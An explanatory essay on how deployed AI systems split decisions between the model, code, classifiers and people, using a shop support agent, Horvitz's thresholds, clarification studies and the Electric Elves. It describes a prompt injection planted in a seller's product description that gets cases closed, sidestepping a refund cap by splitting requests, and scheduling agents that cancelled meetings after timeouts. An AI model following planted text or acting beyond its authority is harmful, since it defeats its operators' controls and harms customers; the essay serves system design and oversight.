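# Allocating initiative between AI models and surrounding software in deployed systems

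## The parts of a deployed AI system and the decisions it makes

A language model takes in text and produces text. By itself it cannot look up an order, send an email or move money, so companies that want it to do these things put it inside ordinary software. That software assembles the text the model receives, reads the model's output, runs other programs when the output specifies them, and shows the result to a customer or an employee. A product's surrounding software is all of its code outside the model. Engineers also call it the "harness", the term used in Bolin (2026), *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, which describes how OpenAI's coding tool Codex works.

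A deployed AI system involves many small decisions, such as when to act, which step to take next, whether to check with a person first and when to stop. The developer can leave each decision to the model or withhold it, and rarely leaves the model all of them or none. For example, the same product may let the model choose its words freely but give it no power over money.

### The agent loop

Most products that let a model use tools run the model in a loop. Anthropic documents one such loop for its Agent SDK, a kit for building agents on its Claude models, and Bolin describes nearly the same one at OpenAI. The simplified version below marks every line that requires a decision.

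```
 1  wait for a trigger                             # DECIDE: start a run at all?
 2  history = instructions + tool list + message   # DECIDE: what does the model see?
 3  repeat:
 4      output = model(history)                    # DECIDE: answer, ask, or call a tool?
 5      if output has no tool call:
 6          send output to the customer; stop      # DECIDE: is the work over?
 7      if permitted(output.call):                 # DECIDE: run it, refuse it, ask a person?
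 8          result = run(output.call)
 9      else: result = "refused"
10      history = history + output + result
11      if turns or spending exceed the limit: stop   # DECIDE: how long to go on?
```

A tool call is a request, in structured output, for the software to run a named function with given arguments, e.g. `look_up_order(order=5512)`. The software, not the model, runs the function on line 8, after any checks the developer has put on line 7. Strands Agents' *Agent Loop*, the documentation of another agent kit, describes how the software validates the request against the tool's schema (the declared list of its arguments), finds the tool, runs it and formats the result for the model. If the tool fails, the software returns the error to the model as an ordinary result, and the loop continues.

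The software returns a refusal the same way. When a check in Anthropic's kit denies a call, Claude receives a rejection message instead of a result, and it typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed. So a refusal on line 7 blocks only that call, and line 4 determines the next step. If the software refuses a $90 refund, nothing in the loop as written prevents two requests for $45 refunds.

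Line 2 matters because the model can only work with what the history contains. When the history nears the most that the model can take in at once, Anthropic's kit replaces the older part with a summary, which may leave out instructions from early in the conversation. A standing rule such as "no refunds on sale items" therefore belongs in text that the software adds to every request.

The loop normally ends on line 6, when the model returns text and no tool call. Bolin points out that this last message may be an answer to the user's request or a follow-up question. In both cases, control goes back to the user.

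A run can also end at line 11, when it reaches a limit. Without limits, it continues until the model stops requesting tools, which Anthropic considers fine for a narrow task and risky for an open-ended one. In the company's example, an agent fixes failing tests in four turns. It first runs the tests, then reads the files, then edits the code and reruns the tests, and finally reports. A limit of two turns would have stopped it before the edit. A run can exceed a spending limit because the software learns what a response cost only after the response arrives. The overshoot can be as much as the price of one response, plus whatever any helper agents spend before they stop.

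### A shop's support agent

An online shop might put such a loop behind its customer chat. The agent has tools to read orders, track parcels, write to customers, issue refunds and pass a case to staff. A customer writes that a kettle arrived cracked. On the first pass, the model requests the order, and the software returns a record showing that it cost $38 and was delivered four days ago. On the second pass, the model requests a $38 refund, and the software checks that the amount is within its limits and pays it. On the third pass, the model writes a short apology without calling a tool, which ends the run.

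That was an easy case. The decisions behind it are easier to see when the facts are less kind.

| Decision | Line | A case where it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to speak first | 1 | A parcel has not moved for six days, and the customer has not complained yet. |
| What to ask | 4 | The agent could request a photo of the damage or take the customer's word. |
| Which tool to use | 4 | The order record and the parcel tracker disagree about the delivery date. |
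| Whether a refund is due | 4, 7 | The crack is a hairline and the kettle still works. |
| How large it may be | 4, 7 | The customer would keep the kettle for half the price back. |
| Whether a person must approve | 7 | The item is a $180 espresso machine. |
| How long to keep trying | 11 | The tracking service has failed four times in a row. |
| When to hand over | 4, 11 | The customer mentions a burn and a lawyer. |
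| When to stop | 6 | The shop has paid the refund, and the customer has gone quiet. |

Several of these decisions contain smaller ones. Whether a refund is due depends partly on whether the customer wrote within, say, thirty days of delivery, which is a simple date calculation. It also depends on whether a hairline crack counts as damage, which requires reading the complaint and judging it. A designer who treats the row as one decision will wrongly assign either the calculation to the model or the judgement to the code.

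### Four possible deciders

Any of these decisions can go to the model, a deterministic rule, a second model or a person. The model decides through what it writes on line 4. A deterministic rule is ordinary code that gives the same result for the same input, whatever the model has written. In a sense, the rule is also a person's decision, made months earlier for every case at once. A second model typically has the narrower job of judging whether a proposed action should go ahead. The person may be the customer, who can confirm an address, or a member of staff, who can approve a payment.

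The same line can have more than one decider. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, line 7 can have three besides the model that made the request. Under Anthropic's permission rules, a deny rule blocks a tool, an allow rule lets it run without manual approval, and an ask rule leaves the decision to a person. A refusal stops the turn unless the person adds a comment, in which case Claude receives the comment as the reason and continues working. The product's "auto mode" uses a second model, a classifier. Developers can also attach hooks, their own small programs that run before a call and can block it.

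When several checks apply to the same action, their order matters. Anthropic has hooks run first, but a hook that returns "allow" does not skip the deny and ask rules that follow. If hooks return different decisions, according to Anthropic's guide to them, deny beats ask and ask beats allow, so one check's approval cannot override another's denial. The shop would want the same property. If a second model judges a $180 refund reasonable, the rule that sends large refunds to staff should still apply.

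### Initiative and authority

Initiative means starting an action or choosing what happens next. Authority is the power to make a decision take effect. People often have both at once, so they have little reason to distinguish them, but in software one component can easily have initiative while another has authority.

Suppose the shop's code pays refunds up to $50 automatically and holds anything larger. A customer reports that the $180 espresso machine arrived broken. The model reads the order, decides that the customer should get the money back, and requests `issue_refund(order=7140, amount=180)`. The code queues the request and doesn't pay until an employee approves it. The model had the initiative because it chose the action, the amount and the timing, but only the code can release the payment.

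An employee who works through that queue has authority but very little initiative, so approval can catch only the mistakes that the model submits as requests. The employee can stop a refund that the shop does not owe. But if the model wrongly tells a customer that no refund is due, it makes no request, and the staff have no reason to look into the case.

Code can also initiate contact. When a nightly job finds parcels that haven't moved for six days and starts a model run for each, the code determines that the system will send a message before anyone asks, and the model only writes it.

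Designers can easily give a model more authority than they intend, because a limit can appear in its instructions without any software enforcing it. According to Bolin, Codex's software sends the model a description of the permissions in force, including which folders it may write to and when to ask before running a command. Separately, Codex runs commands in a sandbox, a confined environment that enforces the restrictions. The sandbox covers only the command-line tool that Codex itself provides, so tools from outside servers have to enforce their own limits. If a shop writes "never refund more than $50" into the instructions but connects a payment tool that accepts any amount, it has given the model authority to refund any amount, even though the instruction may well make large refunds rare.

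### Control signals and prompt injection

Customers read much of what the shop's model writes, but some of its output is for the surrounding software. A control signal is a part of the model's output that this software treats as an instruction, such as "done", "needs approval" or "hand over". The software acts on the form of the signal and does not check whether it fits the facts. If the model calls `hand_over(reason="customer upset")`, the code moves the case to the staff queue even if the customer is cheerful.

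Some control signals are easy to overlook because they do not look like commands. The ending on line 6 is one example, because the software treats the absence of a tool call as "done". A message that promises a refund therefore ends the run even if no refund call came before it. Control signals take many other forms, from fixed status fields to confidence scores, but all of them let the model's output affect what the surrounding code does.

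That control is a security problem, since the model produces its signals after reading text from strangers. Prompt injection is text that someone plants in material the model reads, meant to make the model follow someone other than its user or operator. If the shop also lists goods from outside sellers, one of them could add a line to a product description saying that support assistants should mark complaints about the item as resolved. When a customer complains about the item, the model requests the order, the software fetches it with the description attached, and line 10 adds the planted sentence to the same history that holds the shop's instructions.

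Model providers try to keep such texts apart. In OpenAI's interface, as Bolin explains, each message has a role that indicates how much weight its content should have, and the system's and developer's text rank above the user's. The model has to learn to follow this ranking in training, because the loop's code doesn't enforce it. If the injection succeeds, the model outputs a well-formed "case closed" and the software closes the case.

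A customer who lies about a cracked kettle is committing ordinary refund fraud, which human clerks also face, not prompt injection. The seller's trick is different because the text influences the agent without the customer or the shop knowing.

### Where the two research traditions come from

Research on mixed-initiative systems, in which either the person or the machine can take the lead, goes back to SCHOLAR, a geography tutor that Carbonell presented in 1970. SCHOLAR drew on a network of facts instead of prewritten questions, so it could answer students as well as quiz them. In a transcript from Collins (1974), *Comparison of Two Teaching Strategies in Computer-Assisted Instruction*, the program asks for the capital of Chile, the student asks for some Chilean cities instead, and the program lists them and returns to its question. In Collins's small experiments, the freedom to ask questions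 added little to what students learned; most of the benefit came from a second, deeper pass over the material. By the 1990s, researchers were debating initiative in everyday software. In *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (1997), Ben Shneiderman and Pattie Maes argued over programs that act unprompted. Shneiderman wanted predictable interfaces whose users take responsibility for their actions, while Maes thought overloaded people would have to delegate and accept some loss of control, though she also called the two approaches complementary. Marti Hearst, introducing the essays by Allen, Horvitz and colleagues in *Mixed-Initiative Interaction*, suggested that letting each side contribute what it does best might be what was missing. Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, described a calendar assistant that waits, asks or acts depending on how likely the user is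 to want help.

Adjustable autonomy, in which the power to decide moves between machine and person while the system runs, has roots in robotics. A radio signal to Mars and back can take 40 minutes, too long for anyone on Earth to steer a rover over long distances. *Adjustable Autonomy for Human-Centered Autonomous Systems on Mars* (Dorais, Bonasso and colleagues, NASA, 1998) proposed rovers that cross dull terrain alone but let an astronaut take over the driving, or just the camera. A person, another system or the rover's own software could change the level of autonomy during operation. The same problem arose with personal assistant software in offices. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) reported on software agents called Friday, which rescheduled meetings and ordered meals for a research group over more than six months. Each agent had to work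 out when to decide for itself and when to transfer the decision to a person who might never reply. Some users always wanted to make certain decisions themselves, so the researchers added constraints that let users forbid or require an action.

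## When to act, when to ask and when to wait

A customer whose kettle has not shipped yet writes that another shop sells the same one for less. The customer may want to cancel, may be hoping for a price match, or may only be grumbling. The shop's agent can cancel the order, ask whether the customer wants that, or reply politely and leave the order alone. In 1999 Horvitz worked out how a program could choose among options like these. His rule uses the probability that the user wants the action and numbers for how good or bad each outcome would be.

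### Horvitz's rule

In the simplest case, the agent cannot ask the customer and can only act (cancel the order) or wait. The customer either wants to cancel or does not, so there are four possible outcomes. The designer gives each outcome a utility, a number for how good it is for the customer.

| | Customer wants to cancel | Customer does not |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cancels | 1 | 0 |
| Agent waits | 0.5 | 1 |

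Waiting when the customer wanted to cancel still scores 0.5, because the customer can write again. Now let p be the probability, given what the message contains, that the customer wants to cancel. The expected utility of each choice is the average of its two outcomes, weighted by how likely they are:

```
EU(act)  = p × u(act, wanted)  + (1 − p) × u(act, unwanted)  = p
EU(wait) = p × u(wait, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(wait, unwanted) = 1 − 0.5p
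```

When p is 0, waiting is worth 1 and acting is worth nothing. As p rises, acting gains value and waiting loses it, until the two are equal at p = 1 − 0.5p, or p = 0.67. Horvitz calls this crossing point p*. Above it the agent should act, and below it the agent should wait. For any four utilities, the formula is:

```
p* = a / (a + b)

a = u(wait, unwanted) − u(act, unwanted)    what an unwanted action costs
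b = u(act, wanted) − u(wait, wanted)        what a wanted action gains
```

In the example, a is 1 and b is 0.5. An unwanted cancellation does twice as much harm as a wanted one does good, so the agent should cancel only if the odds that the cancellation is wanted are better than two to one.

Suppose the agent can also ask the customer, who will reply. Asking has a utility of 0.9 if the customer wants to cancel, since it only delays things a little, and 0.8 if the customer doesn't, since it is a small nuisance. Its expected utility is then 0.9p + 0.8(1 − p), or 0.8 + 0.1p, which gives a third line. This line crosses the line for waiting at p = 0.33 and the line for acting at p = 0.89, so the agent waits below the first value, asks between the two, and cancels above the second. The old threshold of 0.67 no longer matters because it falls inside the asking range. A remark about a cheaper kettle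 might put p at 0.5 and lead the agent to ask, while "please cancel my order" would put p near 1 and lead it to cancel.

The asking range exists only because a question reduces utility so little. If the utility of asking were 0.2 lower in both cases, the line for asking would only touch the point where the other two lines cross, and the agent would never gain by asking. Horvitz also expected the utilities to change with the situation. An unwanted action does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, which raises the threshold for acting. A user in a hurry loses more when the program fails to help, which lowers the threshold.

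An irreversible action changes the picture in a particular way. If the kettle was the last one in stock at a sale price, the shop cannot restore the order after a mistaken cancellation, so u(act, unwanted) should be much lower than 0. (Horvitz keeps utilities between 0 and 1, but stretching the scale leaves the thresholds where they are.)

| u(act, unwanted) | Agent starts asking at | Agent stops asking and acts at | p* if it cannot ask |
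|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| −2 | 0.33 | 0.97 | 0.86 |
| −10 | 0.33 | 0.99 | 0.96 |

As the penalty grows, the lower threshold doesn't change, because it comes from comparing waiting with asking, and neither cancels anything. The upper threshold rises towards 1 but never reaches it, so a high enough reported probability will trigger the action however large the penalty is. A shop that never wants to cancel without confirmation therefore has to write that into its code as a separate rule.

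The agent can also learn more without asking the customer. In *Reflections on Challenges and Promises of Mixed-Initiative Interaction* (2007), Horvitz mentions "additional sensing" alongside dialogue as a reason to pause. The shop's agent can read the order record first, which requires nothing from the customer and may settle the matter. If the kettle left the warehouse an hour ago, the agent can no longer cancel the order and should talk about returns instead.

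### LookOut

Horvitz tried out the rule in his calendar assistant LookOut, an add-on for Microsoft Outlook. Whenever the user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that the user would want to see the calendar or schedule an appointment. If the probability was high enough, it opened the calendar with a draft appointment filled in.

The probability came from a text classifier, a program that learns from examples which words separate one kind of message from another. It was first trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling. LookOut kept collecting examples during use, and stored a message as relevant if the user opened the calendar soon after reading it. Users could set a schedule for retraining.

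LookOut used a separate model to time its offer. Horvitz and his colleagues recorded how long people spent on a message before opening the calendar themselves, and found that this time grew with the length of the message along an S-shaped curve. LookOut waited about that long before making its offer. Users could set a fixed delay instead or have the program fit a curve to their own habits.

Users could also set the thresholds, either directly or by entering utilities from which LookOut computed them. In manual mode the program never acted by itself, but it could display a red check mark whenever it would otherwise have done so. A cautious user could therefore check its decisions before letting it act on them.

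When LookOut could not work out an exact date and time, it opened the most relevant day, week or month and left the rest to the user. Similarly, a shop agent that can't tell which of two orders a customer wants to cancel could show both. This is less than the customer wanted, but more useful than cancelling the wrong order.

These features put into practice most of the twelve principles that Horvitz proposed for mixed-initiative systems. Automation should offer real value beyond what people can do by hand. The system should consider its uncertainty about the user's goals, time its offers to suit the user's attention, weigh the benefits and drawbacks of acting, and ask when an uncertainty matters. Users should be able to start and stop the service easily and refine its results. Poor guesses should cause them little trouble, and the service should become less precise as uncertainty grows. The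 system should also be polite, keep recent interactions in memory, and continue learning from the user.

The way LookOut divided the decision is at least as useful today as the list. A learned model supplied only the probability, and ordinary code compared it with thresholds that the user could read and change in the settings. If the program interrupted too often, the user could raise a threshold without retraining the model.

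Products built on language models usually lack this separation. The model asks by writing a question and acts by requesting a tool, so a single output combines its estimate of what the customer wants with its judgment of how much harm a mistake would do. A shop could restore the separation by requiring the model to return its estimate as a probability, which code would then compare with a threshold. This would work only if the probability were reliable.

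### Whether language models know that they are unsure

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often the predicted outcomes occur. For example, nine in ten messages it scores at 0.9 come from customers who want to cancel. If a model instead gives 0.92 to a group of messages where the true figure is 0.7, the agent cancels, which is worth 0.70 on average, when asking would have been worth 0.87. The thresholds are still correct, so inspecting them won't reveal the fault.

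Several experiments from 2026 tested the simpler question of whether models ask when a request is incomplete. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used 48 computer tasks, such as setting folder permissions or writing a report from access logs, each written in seven versions. One version was complete, and in the other six the goal, the context or the constraints were either vague or missing. The researchers ran five models in four harnesses, for 20,160 runs in all. Agents succeeded in 76.5% of runs with complete instructions and 12.5% when the goal was missing. Yet across the incomplete versions, agents in three of the harnesses asked for clarification in only 8.5% to 10.7% of runs, and agents in the fourth did so in 26.6%. Asking varied more between harnesses than between models, largely because of that fourth harness, so a developer may be able to change how often an agent asks without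 changing the model.

The results for constraints are the most worrying for a shop. When Huang and colleagues left out a restriction, such as a ban on reading protected material, agents finished 77.5% of the tasks, slightly more than with full instructions. Every run that finished the task broke the missing rule. The test is harsh, since nobody had told the agents about the rule, but it resembles a shop forgetting to tell its agent that sale items are not refundable. The customer's request is clear, so the agent issues the refund. Better calibration of p would not help, because p measures what the customer wants and does not cover the shop's rules.

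Nobody answered the agents' questions in that experiment, so the researchers estimated the benefit of answers by substituting results from runs with complete instructions. They estimated that answers would have raised the success rate by 24 percentage points when the instructions lacked the goal, but by only 3 when they lacked a constraint, mainly because agents rarely asked about constraints.

*LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) removed information from tasks that agents could otherwise do and let the agents ask questions, which another language model answered in the role of the user. On a set of 100 incomplete tasks, the share that GPT-5.2 solved at least once in three attempts rose from 42% to 74% when it could ask. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained the same 32 points, but it asked in 73% of its attempts, compared with 97% for GPT-5.2, and asked fewer questions each time. More questions therefore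 did not mean better ones, and a language model acting as judge found needless questions in 38% of the attempts in which GPT-5.2 asked something. Newer models have since replaced both, so the comparison matters more than the figures.

How often a model asks also depends heavily on the set-up. In simulated office tasks, Pu and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 asked in 87% of attempts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 79% and Gemini 3 Flash in 32%. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) used incomplete tasks from the same collection and reported 52%, 23% and 0% respectively. The models that did ask put their first question, on average, 43% to 50% of the way through the run, by which point a shop agent may already have cancelled the order.

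Developers can use instructions to influence how often a model asks questions. Pu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 in some runs that the user was waiting to answer, and in others that the user was very busy and should be interrupted only to prevent a factual failure. Over 300 attempts, the number of questions fell from 266 with the first instruction to 124 with the second. The benefit of being able to ask also fell, from 25.6 points of progress on the tasks to 16.7. The second instruction in effect raised Horvitz's cost of asking, and the model asked less, as it should. But a prompt is a poor substitute for a numerical setting, because nobody can tell beforehand how far a given wording will move the threshold.

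A shop that uses a reported probability needs to keep checking it against what customers turn out to want. Samani and Atkeson (2026), in *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility*, warn that such checks hold only for the model and the kinds of input that produced the evidence, so the shop would have to repeat them after every model update. They also point out that a system observes the outcomes only of the decisions it carries out or checks. If the agent always waits when p is below 0.33, the shop seldom learns how many of those customers wanted to cancel. Asking a small random sample of them would let the shop estimate that number, though a few of the questions would be unnecessary.

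### KnowNo and thresholds with a guarantee

Designers can also set a threshold from past cases without assuming that the model's scores are accurate probabilities. KnowNo, a 2023 method for robots that follow instructions in ordinary language, did this with a statistical technique called conformal prediction. As Samani and Atkeson describe it, a language model proposes several possible next actions and scores each one. The robot keeps every action that scores above the threshold. If only one remains, the robot takes it. Otherwise, it asks the user to choose.

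The guarantee comes from how the designers choose the cut-off. Suppose the shop wants the right action to reach the cut-off 90% of the time, and has 99 past messages whose right actions its staff have recorded. It looks up the score the model gave each right action, sorts the scores from highest to lowest, and takes the 90th as the cut-off. The right action for a new message also has a score, which the shop doesn't know. If the new message is the same sort of message as the old ones, that score is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The chance that it reaches the cut-off is therefore at least 90 in 100.

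This argument holds even if the model's scores are poor. Poor scores lower the cut-off, so more actions pass it and the agent asks more often. A bad model therefore leads to extra questions rather than harmful actions, which makes this method much better than comparing an untested probability with a fixed threshold.

The argument requires the old and new cases to be exchangeable, meaning they come from the same source and their order carries no information. A sale, a new product range or a change of model can break that assumption, as can a customer who words a message to push a score up. The guarantee is also an average over all messages, so a rate of 90% may combine 99% on common requests with far less on rare ones.

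KnowNo's cut-off also differs from Horvitz's thresholds in that it limits how often the agent is wrong, regardless of how much harm each error does. The shop could compensate by requiring the agent to be right 99.9% of the time for irreversible actions, but it would then need at least 999 messages with known answers. With fewer, the method has to keep every option, so the agent would always ask.

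### Assistants that speak first

In the examples so far, the customer has written to the shop first. If a parcel has not moved for six days, the agent must decide whether to write to the customer, who may not want to hear from it yet. Most experiments on unprompted help have studied programmers, because a code editor records exactly what its user was doing when the help arrived.

*Need Help?* (2024) found the clearest benefit. Each of 65 students programmed for 20 minutes with an ordinary chat assistant and for 20 minutes with one that also made suggestions unprompted. The researchers tried three versions of the second assistant, which raised the share of tests that the students' code passed by about 12% to 18%. Some of this gain may have come from the second assistant's access to the students' code, which the ordinary assistant could not see, rather than from its unprompted suggestions.

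The versions differed much more in how people felt about them. Two left at least 20 seconds between suggestions, and 80% and 90% of their users preferred them to the ordinary assistant. Another waited only 5 seconds and offered five suggestions at a time instead of three. Only 47% of its users preferred it, and some called it distracting or annoying, although users' test results improved about as much as with one of the slower versions. A shop that measured only how many cases its agent resolved could easily miss such irritation.

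*Assistance or Disruption?* (2025) found that users rated tools that stepped in unprompted as more disruptive, while completion times did not differ significantly. Eighteen students each used three tools: one that responded only when asked, one that stepped in unprompted, and one that stepped in but also displayed where it was working and what it was doing. On a seven-point scale, they rated the disruption at 1.56, 4.61 and 3.78 respectively. They did need less time to take in each contribution from the unprompted tools, about 19 seconds compared with 35.

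The researchers also recorded what triggered each of 398 unprompted interventions. Students took up 73% of those that followed a pasted block of code and 67% that followed a test run of the program. Idleness was a poor trigger. The designers had assumed that a student who had not typed for 30 seconds was stuck or had attention to spare, but students reported that they were often thinking hard.

In *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026) observed 15 professional developers at their normal work for five days. The developers took up 52% of the offers that appeared after a commit, the step at which a programmer records a finished piece of work. After rejecting an edit by the AI, they took up only 31% of offers and actively dismissed 62%. The study had no control group, and the number of active users fell from 18 to 8, so the later figures come from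 those who liked the tool enough to keep it on. Still, like the student experiment, the result suggests that people accept interruptions more readily when they have just finished something.

In both studies, fixed triggers in the software determined when an offer could appear. Leaving the timing to a language model looks less promising. *When Should AI Chime In?* (2026) had models replay group chats and choose when to join in, and they tended to speak too early. In *Oops, Not Now* (2026), four of the ten players who tested a game's support agent objected to help they had not requested, but several of those who disliked the interruptions valued the agent's explanations when they had asked for them.

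Users can also choose the delay themselves. In *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI*, Luo, Caetano and colleagues (2026) gave sliding-block puzzles to 66 people in three equal groups. One group had no help, another could press a button for it, and the third received it automatically after a period of inactivity that each person had set beforehand. The help came from a search algorithm that always found the shortest solution, so both groups that had help got equally good advice. They also performed about the same. The group with the timer rated the help as more useful, although the difference was statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for how much help people had used or how far they had got. Several users praised the help for arriving just when they were stuck, whereas help triggered by idleness had annoyed the students when the designers set the delay. The tasks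 were too different to compare strictly, but the contrast supports LookOut's practice of leaving such settings to the user.

Interruptions disrupt a customer waiting for a kettle delivery less than they disrupt a programmer, so the shop can probably send unprompted messages more freely than these experiments suggest. It would still be better to tie each message to an event the customer recognises, such as a missed delivery date, and to have code detect that event. The model can then write the message, and a setting in the customer's account can control whether and how soon such messages arrive.

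## Handing a decision to a person and taking it back

Horvitz's thresholds for asking and acting assume that the person will answer. When the shop's agent asks an employee whether to refund a $180 espresso machine, the employee may be at lunch while the customer waits. The agent can wait longer, decide alone, or do something that makes the delay less harmful. Research on adjustable autonomy offers a way to plan for this. It grew out of older work on how much of a task to give to a computer.

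### Ten levels and four functions

In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), Sheridan and Verplank studied underwater vehicles whose operators control the arms and cameras remotely. They described ten levels of automation, from a person doing everything to a computer doing everything. The table lists the levels as later writers usually quote them and applies them to the refund.

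| Level | What the computer does | The $180 refund |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | An employee reads the case and decides. |
| 2 | Lists the options | The screen shows refund, replacement, repair and refusal. |
| 3 | Narrows them to a few | The screen shows refund and replacement. |
| 4 | Suggests one | The agent recommends a refund. |
| 5 | Acts if the person approves | The software pays once an employee clicks "approve". |
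| 6 | Acts unless the person objects in time | The software pays after ten minutes unless an employee stops it. |
| 7 | Acts, then always reports | The software pays and notifies the staff. |
| 8 | Acts, and reports if asked | The software pays and keeps a log that staff can search. |
| 9 | Acts, and reports if it sees a reason to | The agent notifies staff only of refunds it rates as unusual. |
| 10 | Acts without regard to the person | The software pays, and staff hear nothing. |

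Levels 5 and 6 could look almost the same on an employee's screen, but if nobody responds, the system blocks the payment at level 5 and releases it at level 6.

The shop's agent does several kinds of work, so one level cannot describe it. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) sets a separate level for each of four functions: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do and carrying it out. In the shop, the software can fetch the order, the parcel record and the customer's photo at level 10, since an unnecessary lookup does little harm. Analysis includes judging whether the photo shows a crack. The agent might do this at level 4, offering a reading that an employee can check. Refund decisions could be at level 7 for amounts up to $50 and at level 5 above that. After the decision, code can make the payment at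 level 7.

With separate levels, the shop can correct one fault without changing the rest. If the agent often picks the wrong remedy, the shop can lower the level for deciding and keep the fast lookups. But the functions still depend on one another. An employee who sees the words "damage confirmed" but not the photo can refuse the refund but has no basis for doing so, which makes approval at level 5 only as reliable as the analysis before it.

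### Planning for a reply that may not come

A designer sets these levels in advance, but in adjustable autonomy they can change during a single decision. Scerri and colleagues plan such changes with a "transfer-of-control strategy", an ordered plan that specifies who holds the decision, for how long, and what happens next. They write H for handing the decision to a human, A for the agent deciding alone, and D for delaying the decision, such as by postponing a meeting. H(5)A, for example, means that the agent asks the person, waits five minutes, then decides. In the shop, HDA would mean asking an employee, telling the customer that an answer will take longer, and deciding if the employee still hasn't replied. A plan can also pass the decision to a second or third person.

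The score of a plan depends on how good each party's decisions are, how likely a reply is at each moment, how much delay costs, and what a step that buys time costs and achieves. For a plan that asks a person and takes the decision back at time T, the expected utility is:

```
EU(T) = ∫ from 0 to T of  p(t) × [q_person − W(t)] dt
        + P(no reply by T) × [q_agent − W(T)]

p(t)   how likely a reply is at time t
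q      how much a party's decision is worth
W(t)   what the delay has cost by time t
```

Suppose that employees reply at a constant rate of 0.1 a minute, so that the average reply takes ten minutes. An employee's decision is worth 1.0 and the agent's 0.7. One more minute of waiting brings a 10% chance of getting the better decision. Delay costs little at first, but its cost grows by 0.002t a minute as the customer loses patience, which adds up to 0.001t² after t minutes. The agent should wait as long as another minute gains more than it costs:

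```
gain from another minute = 0.1 × (1.0 − 0.7) = 0.03
cost of another minute   = 0.002 × t
equal at t               = 0.03 / 0.002 = 15 minutes
```

| Agent takes the decision back after | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| 0 minutes (never asks) | 0.700 |
| 5 minutes | 0.800 |
| 15 minutes | 0.845 |
| 30 minutes | 0.825 |
| Never | 0.800 |

By minute 15 an employee has replied in 78% of cases, and the agent decides the rest. Waiting twice as long loses only 0.02, so the shop doesn't need exact figures to choose a reasonable limit. Less obviously, slow repliers should get less time, because each minute of waiting gains less. If employees reply half as fast, another minute gains only 0.015, and the agent should stop waiting after seven and a half minutes.

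This result depends on the penalty for each minute of delay growing over time. If the penalty were a steady 0.02 per minute, the gain of 0.03 would always exceed it and the agent should never take the decision back. At a steady 0.04, it should never ask. Scerri and colleagues proved in general that if the reply rate is constant and the penalty per minute does not grow, an agent that has handed over a decision should leave it with the person indefinitely. Real reply rates are seldom constant, however. An employee who has been silent for an hour has probably gone home, and a falling reply rate is itself a reason to take the decision back.

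Gaining more time can improve the plan. Suppose that at minute 15 the agent tells the customer that the shop needs a little longer, and that this returns the penalty for delay to its starting rate. Waiting another 15 minutes is then worth 0.145 more than deciding at once, so the message is worth sending if annoying the customer lowers the score by less than that. If the annoyance lowers it by 0.05, the score of the whole plan rises from 0.845 to 0.866. The improvement is small because the agent sends the message in only 22% of cases. Such steps help most when the chance of a reply is moderate. If the employee replies promptly, the agent doesn't need more time, and if the employee is away, waiting longer won't produce a reply.

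A language model can't carry out such a plan by itself, because its run normally ends when it hands over a case. The surrounding software has to keep the timer and start a new run when time is up. It should also apply the same limits as before. If the shop never pays more than $50 without approval, that limit should still hold after 15 minutes without a reply, and the agent's fallback has to be something it is authorized to do, such as arranging to collect the machine for inspection. The 0.7 in the calculation should then be the value of that fallback, not of a refund.

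### The Electric Elves

Scerri and colleagues developed this method after a simpler one had failed in their own offices. Their project, the Electric Elves, gave each member of the research group an agent called Friday. In the first version, whenever Friday faced a decision, it recorded about a dozen facts and asked its user which action was best and whether it should make such decisions alone in future. From the answers it learned two decision trees (sets of branching questions), one to choose the action and the other to determine whether Friday or the user would decide.

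When the second tree assigned a decision to the user, Friday waited indefinitely for a reply, while colleagues sat in the meeting room without hearing from it. The researchers then added a five-minute limit, after which Friday acted alone. This worked better at first, but round-the-clock use produced failures that the paper calls dramatic.

Two of the four errors resulted from the time limit. One Friday agent cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when its user did not reply in time, and another volunteered Tambe, one of the researchers, for a presentation he did not want to give. A third cancelled a meeting with the division director because it had generalised too far from its training examples. A fourth postponed one meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time. Each postponement was correct under the rule it had learned, but the rule did not account for the nuisance to everyone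 else.

Five minutes was a poor limit because users often took longer to reply. Their replies took five minutes on average at their workstations, an hour on a handheld device and about two days when the question was whether to give a presentation. If replies arrive at a constant rate, a five-minute limit expires before the user replies in 37% of cases at a workstation and 92% on a handheld device. When the limit expired, Friday made decisions that its second tree had reserved for the user. In the researchers' analysis, such a limit works well where the agent decides nearly as well as the user and very badly where the user decides ten times better.

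The revised version replaced the trees with a Markov decision process, a model that lists the situations an agent can be in, how likely each action is to lead from one situation to another, and the value of each situation. A standard algorithm then computes the best action for every situation, taking into account what may follow. The model for each meeting had 2,800 situations, which differed in the time left and the user's location, among other things. The values reflected the time colleagues spent waiting, the harm of a wrong announcement and the nuisance of each postponement. A fourth postponement of the same meeting carried an infinite penalty, which in effect prohibited it.

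No single plan was best in every situation. For a small meeting with the user in the office, the researchers calculated a utility of 14.8 if Friday decided alone, −277 if it waited indefinitely for the user, and 41.9 if it asked first and decided itself later. For a large meeting with the user away from the department, asking first had no higher utility than deciding alone, and postponing the meeting as well halved the utility. The algorithm treated users' own rules, such as a ban on moving meetings to lunchtime, as absolute, and avoided actions that might leave it with only options that broke one.

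Ten people used the system heavily from June to December 2000, and it monitored nearly 700 meetings. For most users, about half of the meetings were rescheduled or cancelled, and Friday usually made at least half of those changes without asking. It never repeated any of the four failures, and its remaining mistakes were mostly handing over a decision a few minutes too early. The trial had no comparison group, and some users had built the system, so it is good evidence that the plans fixed known faults but weaker evidence that people outside the project would have liked them. Users also adapted to the software, and some came to meetings a minute or two early in case Friday took them to be late and postponed the meeting.

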